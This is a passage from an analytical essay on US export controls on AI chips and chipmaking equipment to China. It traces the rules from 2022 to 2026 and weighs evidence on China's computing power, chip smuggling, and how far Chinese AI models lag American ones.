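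Concern about Taiwan and a global chip shortage made politicians pay attention to the subject. When the Commission released its report, Robert Work said the United States was "110 miles away" from falling two generations behind, meaning that China might absorb Taiwan and its fabs (quoted by the consultancy WestExec). VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that the report came out during the shortage. But the risk to Taiwan and the shortage are better reasons to build fabs at home than to deny chips to China.

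The case that the papers influenced policy is strongest for the form of the equipment controls, which sort all of China's fabs by node and withhold tools from the advanced ones. Anger at Huawei would have led to more controls on particular companies, and concern about supercomputers would have led to controls on processors, but neither obviously leads to a rule like this. CSET had worked out the approach in detail, and several of its people were in the White House when the administration adopted something like it. Even this evidence is circumstantial, because SMIC's most advanced established process was 14 nm and officials could have chosen that limit without Khan's table.

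The papers did not determine the whole policy, since following them would have let civilian buyers in China keep buying A100s. A reasonable guess is that some tightening of controls was coming anyway, and that CSET's work made the controls broader and technically better on the equipment side.

### The CHIPS Act

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, two months before the export rule. It provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. Sullivan pointed out that this was more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The Act also limits how far companies that take the money can expand in China, through provisions that officials called guardrails.

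The Commission had wanted subsidies and controls to go together, partly because new American fabs would buy equipment and so replace some of the toolmakers' lost sales in China. It thought this might also reassure allied governments, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would sell to those fabs too. Khan had made a similar argument about replacing lost sales, but proposed compensating the toolmakers directly, through research funding. Most of the CHIPS Act money went to companies that build fabs.

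### Revisions from 2023 to January 2025

Nvidia soon designed around the 2022 limits. It lowered the A100's transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its calculation speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, whose score is about 15,800, more than three times the limit. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so neither modified version needed one.

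On 17 October 2023 the bureau announced two new rules, one for chips and one for equipment, which took effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the condition on transfer rates. It kept the score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of density:

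performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this rule, a company could split a powerful design into smaller chips that each stayed below the TPP limit of 4,800. An H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19. If Nvidia split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, but its density would still be about 19.

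A lower tier also covered less powerful chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip the size of the H100. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

The new limits did not cover memory bandwidth. The H20 could move about 4 terabytes per second between its processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), slightly more than the H100. It was poor value for training, but this bandwidth made it quite good for inference, where processors are often idle until data arrives from memory.

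On 2 December 2024, the bureau issued two rules that restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), widened the foreign direct product rule and added 140 companies to the Entity List (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). The HBM restriction addressed a chokepoint that CSET's 2021 map had missed. It mainly hurt Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need separate stacks of HBM for their own processors. Chinese buyers could still get HBM that came inside Nvidia's H20 chip.

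The next month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners would have had nearly unrestricted access, and countries such as China would have had almost none. Most other countries would have had a default national limit equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The CSET papers had discussed third countries mainly as suppliers that might undercut a control, but the bureau now also saw them as places where China might obtain or use the chips.

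American chip companies and several foreign governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but did not set one out in full, so for a year and a half companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

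### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or transfer rates, which addressed a gap officials had found in the 2023 limits. Three months later the administration reversed the decision during negotiations over rare earths. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China.

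By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the H20. President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the U.S. government. In January 2026 the bureau replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP, the bureau's main measure of performance, as the H100, and nearly seven times that of the H20. It also has more memory than the H20.

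Officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than 17 times the number the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country through 2027, though that limit was counted in H100s and some of the licensed chips may be weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

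But the entries in those records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), and only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

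By the summer, the main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it was issuing import licences case by case and had allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. A plausible reason is that Beijing wanted its internet companies to have the computing power without Huawei losing customers at home.

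### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales want to keep China dependent on American chips and deprive Huawei of customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Opponents answer that Chinese AI companies lack computing power most, so each chip helps them catch up. They also repeat the older objections that chips could be diverted to the military and that Beijing is determined to subsidise its own chipmakers.

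Both sides face the difficulty that the benefit and the harm of selling chips to China grow together. If Nvidia sells 800,000 H200s there, Huawei may lose many orders, but Chinese laboratories gain the computing power of those chips. If Nvidia sells only a few thousand, both effects are small. Which effect matters more depends on timing, because the computing power is available immediately, while the damage to Huawei builds up over years.

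Beijing's import licences weaken in particular the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on foreign suppliers. In 2020, Chinese companies could buy any foreign chip they liked, and they overwhelmingly chose Nvidia's. A seller cannot keep a country dependent if that country's government decides how many chips come in and steers most buyers to other suppliers. Because of the licences, the export approvals have also done less harm so far than opponents feared.

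Supporters of the sales can fairly trace their position to Flynn's and Khan's advice to keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use, because they also want to avoid creating a market for Chinese substitutes. But the 2020 proposal required the allies to first deny China the equipment to make advanced chips, and officials to keep the exported chips away from military users. China has since bought large numbers of immersion machines and reached 7 nm, so the first condition has been only partly met. Selling was also supposed to preserve American leverage for later use. The papers propose nothing like a government share of the revenue.

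Opponents of chip sales to China accept the papers' premise that computing power decides who can build advanced AI, and share their long-term goal of letting democratic governments control who gets it. But they have dropped the papers' order of steps. Khan might have reached their position too, since the last stage of the decision procedure was to restrict chips once China could not replace them. The disagreement in 2026 is partly about whether that stage has arrived. Huawei admits it is short of chips, which suggests that China still cannot replace foreign chips in the numbers it wants. That makes a ban more effective now, but it also gives Huawei plenty of waiting customers.

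### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

The earlier rules allowed a Chinese company to rent American chips located in another country. Khan had wanted large rentals to need a licence, and in November 2026 the government found a way to require one by regulating the chips instead of the rental.

Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such companies.

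"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. It is also about a tenth of the combined TPP of the A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The limit therefore prevents a laboratory from renting enough chips to train a leading model, while still letting a small company rent what it needs for ordinary work.

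The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work between them, so that customers cannot avoid it by splitting a large purchase. It still appears to let a company rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, in which chips constantly exchange results, but much less so for inference.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Lutnick had determined these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. At the same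 time, the bureau formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule's text (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)), which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. The rule came out in the same week as the records of the 879,000 approvals. The two policies may also conflict, because Beijing wants ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s abroad, and a foreign data centre that runs those chips for them would now need an American licence, unless existing licences already cover it.

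## Checking whether the restrictions limited China's AI

Whether the restrictions worked depends on which goal they are judged against. In 2020, Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying foreign chips so that the allies could refuse them to military users and other buyers they considered dangerous. They also wanted to slow China's chip industry. By September 2022, Sullivan wanted the United States to have the largest possible lead in technologies such as advanced chips. If Chinese AI companies fell years behind but a Chinese weapons laboratory still got the few hundred chips it needed, the controls would have met Sullivan's goal but not Khan and Flynn's goal of denying chips to military users.

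Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, and comparing the years before and after October 2022 is a poor substitute because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rule came out, and companies everywhere began to buy far more AI chips. Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips than their American rivals, so they would probably have bought fewer even if Nvidia had been free to sell them anything. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

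### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculation divided by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this unit in April 2026 to add up chips from every source. The last column gives ChinaTalk's 90 percent confidence range.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
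|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 86 percent of the legal imports came in chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to the American rules after October 2022, such as the A800, H800 and H20. Gaps in the controls therefore allowed much of what China bought legally.

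Counting in H100-equivalents distorts some of these figures. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit doesn't include memory, the H20's main strength. The unit probably overstates Huawei's chips, which make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the rated speed of a recent Huawei chip but does eight to ten times as much work in a large training run. By that estimate, Huawei's chips do only about half as much training work as their rated speed suggests.

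A second ChinaTalk analysis started from demand, estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but both say their methods involve a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is partly luck.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). If that is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American data centre, then Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million, almost two-thirds of what ChinaTalk counted within China's borders seven months earlier.

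### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips are much harder to count than legally sold ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

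Epoch AI began with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of those chips. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Neither case has been proved in court. A plea deal in one of the smaller cases covers 1,776 H100s.

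The estimate then depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a median of about 700,000. This supports the estimate somewhat, although the range is just as wide. Another check is to compare trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

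Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. It grew partly because the newer chips were more powerful, and partly because the American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 gave Chinese buyers more reason to look for illegal supplies. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded that smuggling was significantly undermining the controls. But smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls still raise costs for the companies that evade them.

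Computing power rented abroad is the most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's total, and may be the largest. The biggest unknown is how much ByteDance uses at an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Most of these rentals were legal until the November 2026 licensing rule.

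ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel over long distances. That objection seems weak for a large cluster in one place, because the chips there exchange results with one another and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and training data. Chinese limits on exporting data might be a bigger obstacle.

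### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts normally express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They combine each model's results on many tests into one score, then find the first American model that reached the Chinese model's score. The lag is the time between the two releases.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

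More recent measurements depend on the tests used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best proprietary models with models whose weights anyone can download. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model.

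The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a much larger gap that spring. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It treated models like students in an exam, in which the chance of success depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

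CAISI fitted these values to 16 sets of tests and converted ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own choice of tests put the same model only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from what the tests measure:

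| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (three tests) | 96 to 97% | 96 to 100% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The gap may look that small because a test can't show much difference between two models that both get nearly everything right. A few percentage points on an easy test can represent many months of progress.

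CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, which is a reason for some caution, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Its finding also fits *How far behind are open models?*, which found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows the same unevenness. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* When Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested its hacking ability, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

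Three to eight months is a reasonable summary of the lag in 2026, but it covers only public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Even eight months is a shorter lag than the difference in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months, or grown 2.5 times a year. If that rate holds in both countries and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective computation grows 7.5 times a year. A country with a seventh of the hardware would then be almost a year behind. This estimate is rough because it compares national totals, while individual companies train the models, and American companies use much of their hardware to serve customers. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models, which is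 called distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons the lag could reach nine months.

### DeepSeek's models as a test

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It scored 94.1 on a composite of tests by SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025 and was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. Many commentators took the two models as proof that the controls had failed.

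DeepSeek's V3 is a weaker test of the restrictions than it seems, because it was trained on H800s, the modified H100s that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2,048 H800s about 57 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, so DeepSeek needed less than 2 percent of the legal supply. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before any of the rules applied.

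V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 chip limits were badly designed, but it provides little evidence about the stricter limits of October 2023. Those had been in force for only 14 months when V3 was released, and they let Chinese companies keep the chips they already owned.

The well-known training cost of $5.6 million is also easy to misread, because DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and left out earlier research and experiments. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power a laboratory uses to develop a model.

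DeepSeek's engineers adapted to the restrictions. To make better use of the H800's slower links to other chips, they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, though those units could not do other work.

DeepSeek's staff have said they were short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report for DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading proprietary models because it had been trained with less computation. The company planned to make up the difference with larger training runs. This admission is more persuasive than most statements about the controls because developers have little reason to invent a weakness in their own product.

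### What Chinese developers said in 2026

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders had played down hopes of soon overtaking the United States in AI. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team said that OpenAI could devote a great deal of computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

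A transcript of Liang's meeting with investors leaked in July. According to Cunningham, Liang said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, roughly equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham thinks these could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of the later stages of training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. But DeepSeek and Moonshot apparently still keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. The developers' preference for Nvidia suggests that rated speed overstates what Huawei's chips can do.

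The strongest evidence that China can manage without Nvidia comes from Meituan, a food-delivery and local services company. In June, it announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked the claim against the model's design and found it technically feasible. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for each piece of text, so training it took about 10²⁵ calculations, or roughly 33 days on the type of chips Meituan probably used. In independent tests, LongCat performed about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

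Training on Chinese chips is slow. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to train a model the size of Kimi K3. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. A laboratory can wait 49 days for one run, but it also has to do many smaller runs to find out what works, and the delays add up.

### Three readings of the evidence

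The controls may have held China back. If so, Chinese companies should have less computing power than they want, pay more for it and produce weaker models where computation matters most. The smuggling premium, the developers' complaints and the results on private tests all fit this. The Institute for Progress projected that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if it allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A. The first figure assumes perfect enforcement, which the United States has never come close to, so the real effect of the controls must be smaller than the difference between the two figures.

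Others think the controls have failed. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome them and that China's models rivalled American ones, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells these chips, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has a better argument. According to 4o4-ai, he was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their developers have. If hardware mattered as much as the 2020 papers assumed, a persistent seven-to-one advantage should probably have produced a larger lead.

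A stable lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them. If Chinese substitutes had made the controls irrelevant, developers would probably have stopped using Nvidia chips for their main training runs and stopped paying extra for smuggled ones.

The third reading is that the controls take effect late because chips last for years. Epoch AI found that developers typically publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so by this pattern the H800s that China bought in 2023 should drop out of frontier training around the end of 2026. Replacing them with Chinese chips will be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that even on very optimistic assumptions about production, Huawei's total AI computing power would fall from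 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI expects less than 4 percent in 2026 and perhaps about 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

If this reading is right, the lag should grow, first in work that needs the most computation, but the evidence for that is mixed. The gap between open and closed models on the private tests in *How far behind are open models?* was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out. But by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was less than half of R1's. As long as Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or import licensed H200s, China doesn't have to rely on Huawei alone. If any of these sources grows quickly, the shortage may never become as severe as the production figures would lead one to expect.

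A modest version of the first reading best fits the evidence so far. The controls have made AI development slower and more expensive in China, but they have not kept Chinese companies from building models within a year of the frontier. Cunningham similarly concludes that the restrictions increasingly affect how Chinese developers design models and clusters, not whether they can build them. The third reading rests on a sound mechanism but depends on forecasts, and the next two years should test it.

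### Did the military go without chips?

The restrictions have a poor record on their original aim of keeping chips from dangerous users. The 2020 military contracts that CSET examined are one piece of evidence. Another is a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it had been on the Entity List since 1997.

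The broad ban of October 2022 did not end such purchases. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips. These reports rely on public tenders, so they cannot show how much the military bought in secret or how often it tried to buy chips and failed.

The delayed upgrade of the Tianhe-2 supercomputer is still the clearest case of restrictions denying China chips, but that machine needed thousands of accelerators, while many military projects need only a few chips.

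The controls have limited China's AI industry more than its army because the industry needs far more chips. Suppose buyers in China try to get a million chips and enforcement stops 90 percent of them. AI companies lose 900,000 chips, which could seriously delay their work. But 100,000 still arrive, and an army that wants only 1,000 can outbid other buyers. Officials would have to stop nearly all smuggling to deny chips to a small, determined and well-funded customer.

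The armed forces can also use models that civilian companies have already trained. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models, so a military user can download one instead of paying to train its own. Cunningham estimates that one of Huawei's 384-chip systems is about the right size to run DeepSeek V4. An army with such a system would not need American chips to run the model.
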